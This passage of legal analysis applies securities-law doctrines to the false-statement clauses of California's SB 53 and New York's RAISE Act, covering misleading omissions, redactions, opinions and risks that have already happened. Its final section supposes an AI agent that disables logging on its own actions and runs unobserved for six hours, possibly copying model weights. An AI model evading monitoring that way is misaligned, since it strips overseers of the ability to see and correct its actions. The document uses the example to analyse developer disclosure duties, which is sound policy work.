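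The false-statement provision matters more when the bad results come from outside the framework, because the duty to summarize covers only assessments "conducted pursuant to" the framework. If an employee finds a problem in an informal experiment, the developer doesn't have to report it under that duty. The developer can list the nine framework tests, labeled as framework tests, and probably not mislead anybody. If it then adds "we have found no evidence that the model can help with biological weapons", the informal result makes that sentence false.

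A developer will sometimes have a good reason to leave out a bad result, and *TSC* shows what a defense might look like. The two companies had told shareholders that an investment bank considered the exchange fair and that the exchange offered a substantial premium over the market price. They had not disclosed a later letter in which the bank valued part of the payment at about $3.50 a unit, below its market price of $5.25. At that value, the apparent premium on TSC's common stock fell from 22% to 2%. The appeals court concluded that the companies had published the good news and omitted the bad.

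The Supreme Court would not rule against the companies without a trial. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the letter seemed to contain nothing new, since a partner at the bank had already warned TSC's board that the price would probably fall and had still called the exchange fair. The companies also argued that the comparison used the wrong date. With share prices from early October, when they set the terms, the premium was 14% even at the lower value.

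A developer could likewise argue that a test was broken or that it had used the wrong baseline. Tests do break, and a system card that recorded every failed run would be unreadable. But if the developer reruns the tests that the model fails and never checks the ones that it passes, its list of valid results is itself misleading.

### Permitted redactions

Both states allow redactions that are "necessary" to protect interests such as trade secrets or public safety, so some omissions are lawful even though the missing information is clearly material. For example, a developer should not publish the exact question that got its model to explain how to make a nerve agent. Marian Waldmann Agarwal, another lawyer quoted by Cybersecurity Law Report, expects frameworks to be more heavily redacted than transparency reports because frameworks deal more with risk assessment and cybersecurity.

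A redaction normally misleads less than a silent omission because the reader can see it. Like a company's "no comment," it leaves the reader uninformed but doesn't suggest that there is nothing to know. The developer must also describe and justify each redaction as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, which makes it less likely to mislead. In an extreme case, a developer might argue that even admitting to a redaction would endanger security, and so publish a document that looks complete.

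A developer that is allowed to withhold a fact is still not allowed to contradict it. If it redacts the three bad results from its twelve tests but leaves in the sentence "the model scored below our threshold on every test", that sentence is false. The Court took a similar approach to secrecy in *Basic*, holding that a company's reasons for keeping merger talks confidential may affect whether it has to disclose them, but not whether they are material.

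The developer can nearly always avoid the problem by redacting the dangerous detail and leaving the conclusion. An attacker would learn very little from "The model exceeded our threshold on three tests, whose content we have removed for public safety." If the developer removes the conclusion too, a court should ask whether that was necessary or only avoided embarrassment, which is not a permitted reason for redaction. The redaction rule covers only documents that a developer publishes to comply with the act, so it does not apply to a voluntary blog post or an interview.

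### Vague and aspirational statements

Courts often dismiss securities claims about *puffery*, which means statements too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. The doctrine helps companies because deciding whether a statement is material usually requires a trial, but a judge can dismiss a case about puffery before the plaintiffs see any internal documents.

In Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard (2017), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied this reasoning to an ethics code. HP had promoted its standards of business conduct after an earlier scandal. Its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after an investigation found that he had violated those standards. Shareholders argued that the code had misled them about how HP's leaders behaved. The court disagreed, because a code of ethics describes how a company wants its employees to act and doesn't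 imply that they always do. It worried that the shareholders' theory could turn any corporate wrongdoing into securities fraud. It also noted that SEC rules call for companies to publish such codes, so investors could hardly treat publication as a special assurance.

The Second Circuit, which covers New York, reached a similar result for statements about legal compliance. Cigna, a health insurer, had affirmed the importance of integrity in its code of ethics and told investors in its annual reports that it had policies and procedures for complying with the rules. Regulators sent the company more than 75 notices before imposing sanctions, according to Midpage's *Singh v. Cigna Corp* (2019). In the opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *Singh v. Cigna Corporation*, the court still rejected the shareholders' claim, calling it a "creative attempt to recast corporate mismanagement as securities fraud".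 Cigna had surrounded its statements with remarks about how many complicated regulations it faced. Dorsey & Whitney (2019) report that the court thought these remarks suggested caution rather than confidence about Cigna's compliance.

The court distinguished an earlier case, *Meyer v. Jinkosolar* (2014), in which a Chinese solar-panel maker had described its pollution controls in detail, including monitoring teams on duty around the clock. Investors alleged that the controls were already failing when the company described them. The company could be liable because its description assured investors that it was taking reasonably effective steps. Investors can check a company's claim that it has equipment and people in place.

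Lightdale, Shapiro and Nguyen observe that courts after *Singh* have still let some claims about codes of conduct go ahead, even over boilerplate language. One was against the jeweler Signet, which settled for $240 million, though that suit also concerned its lending to customers. Pomerantz's *Statements About Corporate Legal and Regulatory Compliance Can Constitute Securities Fraud* stresses that the judge in the Signet case did not think *Singh* had changed the law of materiality. Pomerantz represents shareholders and has an interest in that reading, but it seems right, because *Singh* applied the existing test to statements with very little substance.

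### Whether a framework is only an aspiration

Like an ethics code, an AI framework sets out how a company intends to behave, often in hopeful language, and the law requires the company to publish it. A developer could therefore apply the reasoning of the Hewlett-Packard decision almost unchanged, arguing that it published the framework because it had to, so no reader should take publication as a promise that nobody would ever depart from it. The developer could add that the state doesn't need a broad reading of "misleading", because breaching the framework is already a violation, and that treating each breach as a false statement too would let the attorney general seek two penalties for one failure.

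The state has the better argument where a framework is specific. SEC rules require a company to disclose whether it has an ethics code but don't require it to follow the code. SB 53 requires a large developer to "implement" and "comply with" its framework, so a reader who knows this can reasonably treat "we test every frontier model for cyberattack capabilities before release" as a description of what the company does. The act also prohibits misleading statements about compliance with the framework, a prohibition that would be nearly useless if courts treated every claim of compliance as puffery. A company that violates its framework can avoid a second penalty for a misleading statement by not claiming to have complied.

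But courts have found these statements both aspirational and vague, and the duty to comply cures only the first defect, by turning the aspiration into an obligation. *Singh* still applies to a vague sentence like "we are committed to rigorous testing", and Dorsey & Whitney notes that the decision effectively gave companies guidance on wording their compliance statements.

Even vague words have some minimum meaning. A developer that promises "appropriate" testing can defend nearly any program of tests, but if it ran no tests and then announced that it had followed its framework, the announcement would be false on any reading. New York's requirement that frameworks be "in detail" should lead developers to commit to more than this minimum. Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper, told Cybersecurity Law Report that frameworks may look no different with those two words in the law. He may be right,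 but the words at least give New York's attorney general a firmer basis than California's has for challenging a framework full of generalities.

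## How much fault is required, and how opinions are judged

A person can honestly believe a statement that is false and material. Some provisions of securities law penalize only dishonesty, others also penalize carelessness, and others penalize any error at all. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply a single standard, set by the good-faith exemption, to every false statement.

### Levels of fault in securities law

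The hardest kind of fault to prove is *scienter*, an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court required it for private damages suits under Rule 10b-5. Leston Nay, the president of a small Chicago brokerage, had persuaded customers to invest in "escrow" accounts that did not exist, and kept the money. After his suicide in 1968 exposed the fraud, the customers sued the brokerage's auditor, Ernst & Ernst. Nay had a rule that nobody else could open his mail, and the customers argued that a proper audit would have uncovered the rule and then the fraud. But they accused the auditor only of "inexcusable negligence", which the Court held was not enough. Its main reason was that the statute behind Rule 10b-5 prohibits "manipulative or deceptive" devices, and those words describe deliberate conduct.

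The Court left open whether recklessness could be enough for liability. Most federal courts now accept severe recklessness, where the danger of misleading people was so obvious that the speaker must have been aware of it. Justice Harry Blackmun dissented because he thought carelessness could hurt an investor just as much as deception.

Since 1995, private plaintiffs have also had to set out specific facts in their complaint that create a "strong inference" of scienter. The Harvard Law Review's *Private Securities Litigation Reform Act* (2007) recounts that Congress wanted a uniform test, but the appeals courts disagreed about how strong the inference had to be. The Supreme Court settled the question in *Tellabs v. Makor*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Securities Fraud* (2007), the inference must be "cogent" and at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. A case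 can go ahead if the facts in the complaint fit a lie and a mix-up between two departments equally well, but the judge dismisses it if the mix-up is more likely. This rule would not apply to a state attorney general enforcing SB 53.

The SEC can sometimes win without proving intent. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Aaron v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1980), two brokerage salesmen had told customers that Lawn-A-Mat, a lawn-care company, would start selling a small car within six weeks. Lawn-A-Mat had no such plans. Its lawyer phoned the salesmen's supervisor twice to complain, but the supervisor did almost nothing to stop the claims. The Court held that the SEC must prove scienter under Rule 10b-5 and under Section 17(a)(1), which prohibits schemes "to defraud". The SEC does not have to prove scienter under Section 17(a)(2), which covers obtaining money through untrue statements,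 or Section 17(a)(3), which covers practices that operate as a fraud on buyers. Negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, is enough for both.

Section 11 is the strictest. As the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Hochfelder*, a company that issues securities is "absolutely liable" for material errors in its registration statement, however careful it was. Directors, underwriters, and experts such as accountants have a *due-diligence defense*. They escape liability if they show that they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the statements were true.

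### Honest but careless statements

Without the exemption, the AI clause would probably be about as strict as Section 11 is for issuers. The clause contains no word like "knowingly" or "defraud", and in *Aaron* the U.S. Supreme Court relied on the absence of such words from Section 17(a)(2). The exemption makes the clause more lenient, but only for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

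Suppose a system card wrongly reports that a model refused all 200 test requests for help with nerve agents. If the staff who wrote it knew the truth, they did not act in good faith. If they mistakenly copied the figure from another model's results and nobody checked, they acted in good faith but probably not reasonably, so the company has still violated the clause. If the error arose because a grading tool that had passed every earlier check mislabeled some answers, the exemption should apply.

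The standard therefore resembles negligence. It is harder on developers than Rule 10b-5 and easier on them than Section 11 is on issuers.

Congress considered a similar rule in 1934 for false statements in documents filed with the SEC. The draft excused defendants who acted in good faith and "in the exercise of reasonable care" had no ground to believe the statement was false. According to *Hochfelder*, accountants objected that this would create liability for honest errors in judgment. Congress then adopted a defense for anyone who acted in good faith and did not know the statement was false. The AI exemption is closer to the abandoned draft.

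The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 quotes a related objection from business groups, who warned that the bill's penalties risked "punishing good-faith developers for technical mistakes". They were mainly worried about paperwork errors and asked for at least 60 days to fix a violation, but the Legislature did not grant this.

It is unclear whether a developer must investigate before it speaks. Section 11's defense expressly requires a "reasonable investigation", while the AI exemption requires only that the statement was reasonable. A developer that had done no testing could argue that its reassuring statement was reasonable given the little it knew. The state could cite a legislative finding in *California SB 53* (2025) that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. That finding concerns how developers build and deploy models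 rather than what they say about them, so it helps the state only a little. A simpler answer is that a developer can't reasonably vouch for the safety of a model it hasn't examined.

### Who has to prove the exemption

Neither state's law specifies whether the developer must prove that the exemption applies or the state must prove that it doesn't. Courts usually put the burden on the party that benefits from an exception. The layout of the clause supports that approach. The New York State Senate's text puts the prohibitions in one paragraph and provides in another that the subdivision "shall not apply" to reasonable statements made in good faith. Securities law treats comparable defenses similarly. Under Section 12(2) of the 1933 act, for example, a seller who misleads a buyer must prove that reasonable care would not have revealed the error.

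A developer could point to the California Legislature's analysis, which describes the exemption as clarifying what a "materially false or misleading statement" includes. If honest and reasonable statements fall outside the definition, the state might have to prove dishonesty or carelessness as part of its case. But the analysis only paraphrases the bill, and a court should give more weight to the enacted wording.

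| Provision | Fault required | Who has to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5 | Scienter | The investor or the SEC |
| Section 17(a)(1) | Scienter | The SEC |
| Section 17(a)(2) and (3) | Negligence | The SEC |
| Section 11, directors, underwriters and experts | Negligence | The defendant must prove due diligence |
| Section 11, the issuer | None | Does not arise |
| False-statement clause in the AI statutes | Bad faith or unreasonableness | Probably the developer must prove the exemption |

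The burden of proof matters most when records are missing. For example, a safety team might discuss its conclusions only in chat messages, which the developer deletes after 30 days. The deletion would hurt the developer if it had to prove that its statement was reasonable, but help it if the state had to prove that the statement was unreasonable. The statutes' five-year retention rule would not preserve those messages, because it covers only information that developers redact from published documents.

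### Whose knowledge counts

A company acts in good faith only through particular people. Suppose a communications manager announces that a new model scored below the danger threshold on every cyberattack test. She believes it, but her information is two weeks old, and an engineer at the company learned yesterday that the model exceeded the threshold on one of the tests.

Counting only the manager's beliefs would let a company protect itself by keeping the people who write about safety away from the people who test for it. But if every employee's knowledge counted, a large company could hardly ever speak in good faith, because some employee usually knows a contrary fact. A sensible compromise would be to count the knowledge of those who wrote the statement, supplied its content or approved it, and of any manager who learns that it is false and lets colleagues keep repeating it. The trial judge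 in *Aaron* found scienter on similar facts, because the supervisor knew what his salesmen were telling customers.

The choice matters less under the AI clause than under Rule 10b-5, because the statement must also be reasonable. A company that announces test results without asking the testers for the latest ones has been careless, even if its spokesperson was honest.

To show that a statement was reasonable, a developer would need records from the time it made the statement. Useful records would include dated results for the version it released, proof that it set the threshold before seeing those results, any staff objections and the reasons for rejecting them, and the name of whoever checked the final wording. A company may hesitate to keep these records because they could also show that it ignored a warning, but keeping none is riskier because the company probably has the burden of proof.

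### When an opinion is misleading

Many of the most important statements about AI risk are opinions. A developer can report a test score as a fact, but must judge whether the score means the model is dangerous. The leading securities case on opinions is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015).

Omnicare provided pharmacy services to nursing-home residents. In the registration statement for a share offering, it wrote that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued Omnicare, alleging that it had taken kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares sued under Section 11, but they did not accuse anyone at Omnicare of lying.

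The Court held that an honest opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. "The coffee is hot" expresses certainty, while "I think the coffee is hot" admits that the speaker may be mistaken. But an opinion can still create liability in three ways:

- *The speaker doesn't believe it.* A chief executive who says "I believe our marketing practices are lawful" while thinking that they are illegal has misstated her own belief.
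- *It contains a false fact.* "I believe our TVs have the highest resolution because we use a patented technology" is false if the company doesn't use that technology.
- *It omits facts about its basis that a reasonable reader would expect.* "We believe our conduct is lawful" suggests that the company made some serious legal inquiry. It could mislead if the company never consulted a lawyer, or if its lawyers had advised the opposite.

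Readers don't expect every known fact to support an opinion. If six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer doubted it, the company could leave out the doubt, even if the junior lawyer later proved right. The Court sent the case back so that lower courts could consider, among other things, a lawyer's warning that one of Omnicare's contracts carried a "heightened risk". The warning's importance would depend on the lawyer's status and expertise, what else Omnicare knew, and the caveats it had published.

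The rule that an honest opinion isn't false may not carry over to the AI statutes. Section 11 prohibits an "untrue statement of a material *fact*", and the Court remarked that a ban on untrue statements "full stop" would have included opinions. The AI clause bans materially false statements without using the word "fact". An attorney general could therefore argue that a sincere but mistaken opinion is a false statement, which only the exemption can excuse. The developer would reply that "we believe" already admits it could be wrong, so the sentence is true as long as the belief is sincere. Either way, the case would depend on the basis for the opinion, but the attorney general's reading would probably require the developer to prove that its basis was reasonable, while the developer's reading would require the state to prove that the opinion was misleading.

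### "We believe this model does not reach our high-risk threshold"

Suppose a developer's framework defines its high-risk threshold as the point at which a model gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. The framework names six tests for whether a model has reached that threshold. The developer publishes the sentence above in a system card, and three months later outside researchers show that the model was over the threshold all along.

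A court following *Omnicare* would first ask whether the executive who approved the sentence believed it. If she had privately written that the model was over the threshold, the sentence was false when the company published it. If she had thought so but the model was actually below the threshold, there would be no liability, because the U.S. Supreme Court does not penalize someone who intends to lie but says something true.

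The court would then examine the facts stated or implied in the opinion. The sentence implies that the developer has a high-risk threshold, and that would be false if its framework had never defined one. If the developer adds "because it scored below 50% on all six tests", that must also be true.

Finally, the court would compare what the developer did with what a reader would expect:

- *It ran no tests and assumed that the model was as safe as its predecessor.* This is like giving a legal opinion without asking a lawyer, and the sentence is misleading.
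- *It ran all six tests, but on an early version.* Later training made the model more capable. Readers will think that "this model" means the one they can use, so the developer has to tell them about the difference.
- *It tested the released model, which scored below the threshold on all six tests, but a junior researcher thought that better prompts would raise the scores.* Six senior specialists disagreed. This closely matches the Court's example of the junior lawyer, and the developer can leave out the doubt.
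- *The scores were the same, but the doubter was the head of biosecurity.* She had written that the tests could not detect the relevant ability, and executives with no training in biology overruled her. She is also only one person, but her expertise makes the omission hard to defend.
- *The scores were the same, but a government institute had tested the model and told the developer that it disagreed.* The Court thought that investors would have cause to complain if a company called its conduct lawful while knowing that the federal government took the opposite view. The same reasoning applies here.
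- *The model exceeded the threshold on two tests, and the system card explains why the developer discounts them.* If the developer has described the results and its reasons accurately, the opinion is probably not misleading, even though it was wrong.

The setting of an opinion also affects how much work it implies. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that investors expect more care from a formal filing than from an offhand remark, so the same sentence would imply less testing in a podcast than in a system card. More precise opinions also imply more work. In the Court's example, "I believe we have 1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" suggests a closer check than "I believe we have enough supply on hand to meet demand". Likewise, a developer that puts the chance of a biological attack at "below 1 in 10,000" implies that it has some method for producing the number.

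Justice Antonin Scalia disagreed with the majority about whose standard should determine whether an opinion has an adequate basis. He argued that people who rely on an expert also rely on the expert to decide how much investigation is enough, so the expert's opinion implies only that the expert considered the investigation sufficient. This objection is stronger for AI than it was in Omnicare, because most investors know that a company with a legal question should ask a lawyer, but few members of the public know whether six biology tests are enough. Still, under Scalia's approach, a developer would need only to honestly believe that its testing was sufficient. That is hard to reconcile with an exemption that requires a statement to be reasonable as well as honest.

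### Honest mistakes in an immature science

Developers have a fair argument for some protection from liability when they misjudge a model's capabilities. A model may do badly on a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers didn't find the right prompt, and users may find that prompt a week after release. Absolute liability is easier to justify for an audited revenue figure. If every misjudgment could lead to a penalty, a cautious developer might publish test scores without interpreting them.

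Omnicare similarly predicted that liability for opinions would discourage companies from sharing them, but the U.S. Supreme Court was not persuaded. It reasoned that companies have a strong incentive to keep talking because they want to sell, and that they can avoid misleading anyone by disclosing the basis for an opinion or making clear how tentative it is.

The opposite worry is that immature science could excuse almost any false assurance. When experts disagree about how to test a model, a developer can often find a respectable method that makes its own model look safe. Industry custom could make this worse. The Court wrote in *Omnicare* that readers consider an industry's customs, and that following consistent industry practice may sometimes be an adequate basis for a legal opinion. Only a few companies build frontier models, and if they all tested for two days, each could cite the others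 as evidence that two days was reasonable.

The exemption can protect honest scientific error without excusing false confidence. Compare two statements by a developer that knows its tests are unreliable:

- "This model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon."
- "We found no sign in six tests that this model can help a novice make a biological weapon, but such tests can miss abilities that users later discover."

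If the model turns out to be dangerous, the exemption should cover the cautious statement if the developer ran the tests properly, but not the flat assurance, because the developer knew it lacked the evidence to give one. The less reliable the tests are, the harder it is to call such an assurance reasonable. Scientific uncertainty doesn't excuse a mistake about something the developer can easily look up, such as whether it ran all six tests.

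The exemption should also not cover a developer that repeats an old claim after learning that it is wrong. Each repetition is a new statement, and a claim that was reasonable when first made may no longer be reasonable when repeated. It is less clear whether the developer must take the original statement off its website, because the clause prohibits *making* a false statement and neither state expressly requires a correction.

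## Risks described as possible after they have happened

A warning, like a reassurance, can go out of date. Suppose a company warns readers in January that something could go wrong, it does in March, and the company repeats the warning in June. The warning is still literally true, since the event could happen again, but most readers will assume that it hasn't happened yet. Under the *materialized-risk doctrine* in securities law, describing an event as a mere possibility after it has occurred can be a misleading half-truth.

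The doctrine developed from cases about risk factors, the warnings in companies' annual and quarterly reports. Federal appeals courts disagree about how far it extends. The doctrine matters for AI because safety frameworks largely describe what a model could do.

### Google's privacy bug

In the spring of 2018, Google discovered that a three-year-old bug in its social network, Google+, had let outside developers collect data that users had marked as private. Google kept only two weeks of the relevant logs, so it had to estimate how many people were affected, and it put the number in the hundreds of thousands. The Ninth Circuit's *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021) recounts shareholders' allegations that Google's legal and policy staff then wrote a memo warning that disclosure would attract regulators and almost guarantee that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would have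 to testify before Congress. The shareholders alleged that Pichai and other senior executives decided not to disclose the problem.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned in its 2017 annual report that a security breach could drive users away and expose it to legal costs. In its quarterly reports of April and July 2018, Alphabet referred investors to those warnings and added that "There have been no material changes to our risk factors". The Wall Street Journal revealed the bug in October, and Alphabet's share price fell by about $76 over three days.

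The court allowed the claim over the quarterly reports to proceed. It held that warning that something "could" or "may" happen can mislead a reasonable investor when the company knows it already has. The court was deciding whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim, and no jury had tested them.

Alphabet argued that it had fixed the bug before it filed the reports, so there was no longer a risk to disclose. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, because Google's business depends on trust, which a patch doesn't restore. Google had also missed the bug for three years and couldn't measure the damage, which suggested deeper problems with its security controls. The memo described other weaknesses as well. An AI developer that retrains a misbehaving model would face the same difficulty, because retraining may stop the behavior without explaining why the developer's safeguards failed to catch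 it.

### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

Facebook's annual report for 2016 warned that if outside developers had poor security practices, users' data "may be improperly accessed, used, or disclosed". By then, The Guardian had reported that this had happened. About 270,000 people had installed a personality quiz on Facebook, and the quiz's creator had sold data on them and their friends to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. The firm used data on tens of millions of users to build psychological profiles of American voters. Facebook had privately asked for the data to be deleted.

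Facebook warned that someone might misuse the data and that the misuse might then harm the business. The misuse had already happened when Facebook filed the report, but its share price did not drop until March 2018, when newspapers published much fuller accounts. A divided Ninth Circuit panel held in *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2023) that the warnings could still be misleading. A company can't present a breach as hypothetical after it has happened, even if nobody yet knows how much harm will follow.

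The Supreme Court heard oral argument in Facebook's appeal in November 2024. Later that month, it dismissed the case as "improvidently granted", meaning that it decided it should not have taken the case. The dismissal set no precedent, left the Ninth Circuit's ruling in place, and did not resolve the disagreement among appeals courts.

The case then returned to the trial court, the Northern District of California. In February 2026, the judge in *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* let the risk-factor claim proceed as far as it concerns the original sale of data. He rejected a separate theory that Facebook knew Cambridge Analytica had kept using the data after promising to delete it, because the shareholders had given up that argument on appeal.

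Two of Facebook's arguments in that round would be just as tempting to an AI company:

- *The public already knew.* Facebook pointed to The Guardian's story and later articles. The judge replied that most of them mentioned the data only in passing, and that journalists had disclosed the misuse, not Facebook. Facebook itself had said only that it was "carefully investigating".
- *Nobody would try to deceive people this way.* Facebook argued that it made no sense to mislead the public through "risk factors buried in a voluminous SEC filing drafted by lawyers". The judge answered that the whole purpose of these filings is to inform the market.

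The second answer also applies to system cards, which can run to hundreds of pages. The state requires the information in them so that people will have it.

### Tainted chicken in China

In 2015, the Sixth Circuit reached the opposite result in *Bondali v. Yum! Brands, Inc.* Yum owns KFC, and in 2010 and 2011 a laboratory it had hired found banned drug and antibiotic residues in eight of nineteen batches of chicken from one Chinese supplier. Yum did not tell the public until the media began reporting on the problem in late 2012. In its annual report for 2011, Yum warned that food safety problems "have occurred in the past, and could occur in the future". Shareholders argued that this warning presented a current problem as a possible one.

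The court dismissed the suit, reasoning that risk disclosures are "inherently prospective", meaning that they describe possible future harm, not current problems. It quoted a dictionary that defines a risk as a *possibility* of loss. On this view, a reasonable investor would not infer anything about a company's current operations from a warning about the future.

But *Bondali* is weaker authority than this reasoning suggests. The court marked the opinion as not recommended for full publication and left open the possibility that a risk disclosure might support a fraud claim in other circumstances. It also ruled on the narrower ground that the shareholders had not shown that eight bad batches were serious enough to hurt Yum financially. In *Alphabet*, the Ninth Circuit expressly declined to follow the decision.

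Yum's warning was also better than Alphabet's because Yum admitted that food safety problems had occurred before. The Ninth Circuit had itself rejected a claim against Tesla partly because the company acknowledged that it was already having the kind of difficulties it warned about. The two courts might therefore have agreed about many real warnings, despite their opposing views of what a warning is.

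### Rulings in 2025 and 2026

The Second Circuit has since taken a middle position. In 2025 it revived part of a suit against the exercise-bike maker Peloton, which had warned that it could have excess inventory if it misjudged demand. According to Mondaq's *Second Circuit Partially Revives Putative Securities Fraud Class Action Against Fitness Company*, former employees claimed that unsold stock was already piling up at ports.

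In May 2026, the Second Circuit rejected a similar claim against the clothing retailer Gap in *Smith v. The Gap, Inc*. The case concerned a plan to stock every women's item at Old Navy, one of Gap's brands, in every size. Gap overestimated demand for the larger sizes and had to discount them. Meanwhile, it kept referring investors to an older warning that it might misjudge the market and have to cut prices.

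The shareholders argued that a warning is misleading whenever the company fails to disclose that the risk has already materialized in some way. The court declined to adopt that rule. It asked instead whether the warning, read in context, would lead a reasonable investor to believe that the risk had not materialized. Clothing retailers often misjudge fashion, so a reasonable investor would not read Gap's warning as a claim that it had no excess stock. Gap had also admitted that it had "not always predicted" its customers' preferences.

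The Second Circuit contrasted such "ubiquitous" risks with risks that depend on particular events. In Peloton's case, over 91% of the inventory remained unsold, so large discounts were inevitable. In an earlier case, Credit Suisse told investors that it had "no reason to believe" a loss would occur, though it allegedly knew that the loss was virtually certain.

The Ninth Circuit was stricter in a February 2026 case against Funko, which makes pop-culture collectibles. JD Supra's *Ninth Circuit Partially Revives Putative Class Action* reports that the court treated a warning that Funko "must avoid accumulating excess inventory" as an implied statement about the present, so the statutory protection for forward-looking statements did not cover it. A warning about upgrading the company's technology was not misleading, because no delay had yet occurred when Funko made it.

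Business groups objected to the ruling. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supports free enterprise, noted that numerous courts have treated risk disclosures as forward-looking. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and SIFMA, a securities industry association, joined the effort to have the case reheard (SIFMA, *Construction Laborers Pension Trust of Greater St. Louis v. Funko*, 2026). The panel issued an amended opinion on 2 September (Ninth Circuit, *Construction Laborers Pension Trust of Greater St. Louis v. Funko Inc*, 2026).

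California is in the Ninth Circuit and New York is in the Second, so lawyers in the two states would probably start from different precedents when arguing about the same wording. But neither court's rulings would bind a state judge.

### The SEC's settlements and the SolarWinds case

The SEC has used the same theory in its own enforcement actions. The companies below all settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings or allegations.

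| Company and year | What it described as possible, or played down | What the SEC said had happened | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2019 | Misuse of users' data | Facebook had known about the sale to Cambridge Analytica since 2015 | $100 million |
| Mylan, 2019 | The government might dispute its Medicaid submissions | Officials had told Mylan that it had misclassified the EpiPen, its allergy injector | $30 million |
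| Pearson, 2021 | A data breach | Hackers had stolen millions of student records | $1 million |
| Unisys, 2024 | Cyberattacks | Two intrusions had taken gigabytes of data | $4 million |
| Avaya, 2024 | The extent of an intrusion | Hackers had reached more than the emails it mentioned | $1 million |
| Check Point, 2024 | Cyberattacks, in generic terms | Hackers had entered its network | $995,000 |
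| Mimecast, 2024 | The extent of an intrusion | Hackers had taken source code and encrypted credentials | $990,000 |

The four 2024 cases arose from a hack of SolarWinds, whose software many companies and government agencies used to manage their networks. Only the Unisys case closely matches the doctrine. The SEC accused Avaya and Mimecast mainly of minimizing attacks they had disclosed. Two of the agency's five commissioners dissented from the settlements.

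The SEC had less success against SolarWinds itself, which contested the charges. The agency sued the company and its head of information security in 2023. In July 2024, a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the case, including the claim about risk factors. He found that SolarWinds had warned of its exposure to cyberattacks in stark terms and did not have to revise the warning after each incident. He allowed a claim over a security statement on the company's website, which described specific practices such as its password rules. The SEC dropped that remaining claim in November 2025.

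The surviving claim is more instructive for AI because a general warning is hard to prove misleading, while investigators can check whether a description of current safeguards is true. Frameworks contain both, often in the same paragraph.

More SEC cases seem unlikely for now. *Forward-Looking Statements* (2026), a February post on a website for securities lawyers, predicted that claims over "hypothetical risk factors" would not be a high priority for the agency, though they were still having some success in private lawsuits. The AI statutes do not let private plaintiffs sue over false statements, so the doctrine would matter there only if a state attorney general chose to use it.

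### The objection from forward-looking warnings

Companies object that the doctrine rests on a misunderstanding of what a warning is for. If readers understand the risk factors section as a list of things that may go wrong, they won't take silence about past events to mean that none occurred. A cautious company that must attach a history to every warning will also list so many minor mishaps that readers can't find the serious ones. Alphabet asked the Supreme Court to decide whether risk factors must cover only future risks or also risks that have already materialized, and claimed that six appeals courts were split on the question. The Court declined to take the case.

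The argument about readers is right for some warnings. Nobody thinks that a retailer's warning about unpopular clothes means it has never stocked any. But the argument works badly for rare events. If a neighbor warns you that his dog might bite, you will assume that it didn't bite someone this morning.

The doctrine need not lead to over-disclosure, because it does not require a company to list its mishaps. It applies only if the missing fact is material, and a few words are often enough to avoid the problem, as Yum and Gap each did in a single sentence.

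There is also some evidence that companies would respond by adding disclaimers instead of details. *De-Risking Your Risk Disclosures*, which the law firm Morrison Foerster published days after the *Alphabet* ruling, advised companies to consider stating that disclosing a risk does not imply that it hasn't already materialized. It also advised them not to claim "no material changes" if a risk had come to pass. That disclaimer would give readers almost no information, though the advice about "no material changes" would remove a misleading statement.

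### "A model could evade our monitoring"

Suppose a large developer states in a framework published in January that "a model could evade our monitoring", and no model has done so. The statement is accurate, and SB 53 should encourage this kind of candor.

In March, an AI agent working inside the company switches off the logging on its own actions and runs unobserved for six hours. Engineers discover this two days later. Nobody is hurt. In April the company releases a new model, and the system card discusses monitoring again. Whether the discussion is misleading depends on the words:

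- *"A model could evade our monitoring."* The company has repeated its January sentence. Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, this is probably misleading. The Second Circuit's test probably gives the same result, because an agent disabling its logs is a distinct event and not a routine part of doing business. Under *Bondali*, the company would have a good defense.
- *"Our assessment of this risk has not changed since January."* This is Alphabet's "no material changes" in other words. If the March event changed what the safety team thought, the sentence is simply false.
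- *"A model could evade our monitoring, though we have no reason to expect it."* This resembles the Credit Suisse case, and it would be hard to defend in any court.
- *"A model could evade our monitoring. We do not mean to imply that none has."* This is the law firm's disclaimer. Readers can no longer assume that the event hasn't happened, so the company may escape liability, although they still don't know that it has.
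- *"An agent evaded our monitoring for six hours in March, and it could happen again."* This is not misleading, as long as the company doesn't leave out something worse, such as the agent using those hours to copy a model's weights.

The result might differ if the model had evaded monitoring only in a test where engineers tried to make it do so. Such a test shows that a model could evade monitoring, which is what the company wrote. The test might still matter if the company described the danger as remote after the model had succeeded in nine of ten attempts.

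*Bondali*'s reasoning is less persuasive for a framework than for a risk factor, because a risk factor warns about the future while a framework describes what a developer is doing now to control a risk. One of SB 53's ten topics is how the developer manages the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use. Readers of that passage want to know whether the oversight works, and a recent failure is the best evidence available.

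The developer has a better argument, based on the statute's structure, that readers shouldn't expect a framework to list past incidents. The California Legislature created a confidential channel for reporting serious incidents and directed the Office of Emergency Services to publish only anonymized and aggregated information about them each year, starting in 2027. That is a fair reason not to require a list, but a confidential report to the state doesn't correct a false impression that the developer has given the public, and the false-statement clause has no exception for facts reported privately.

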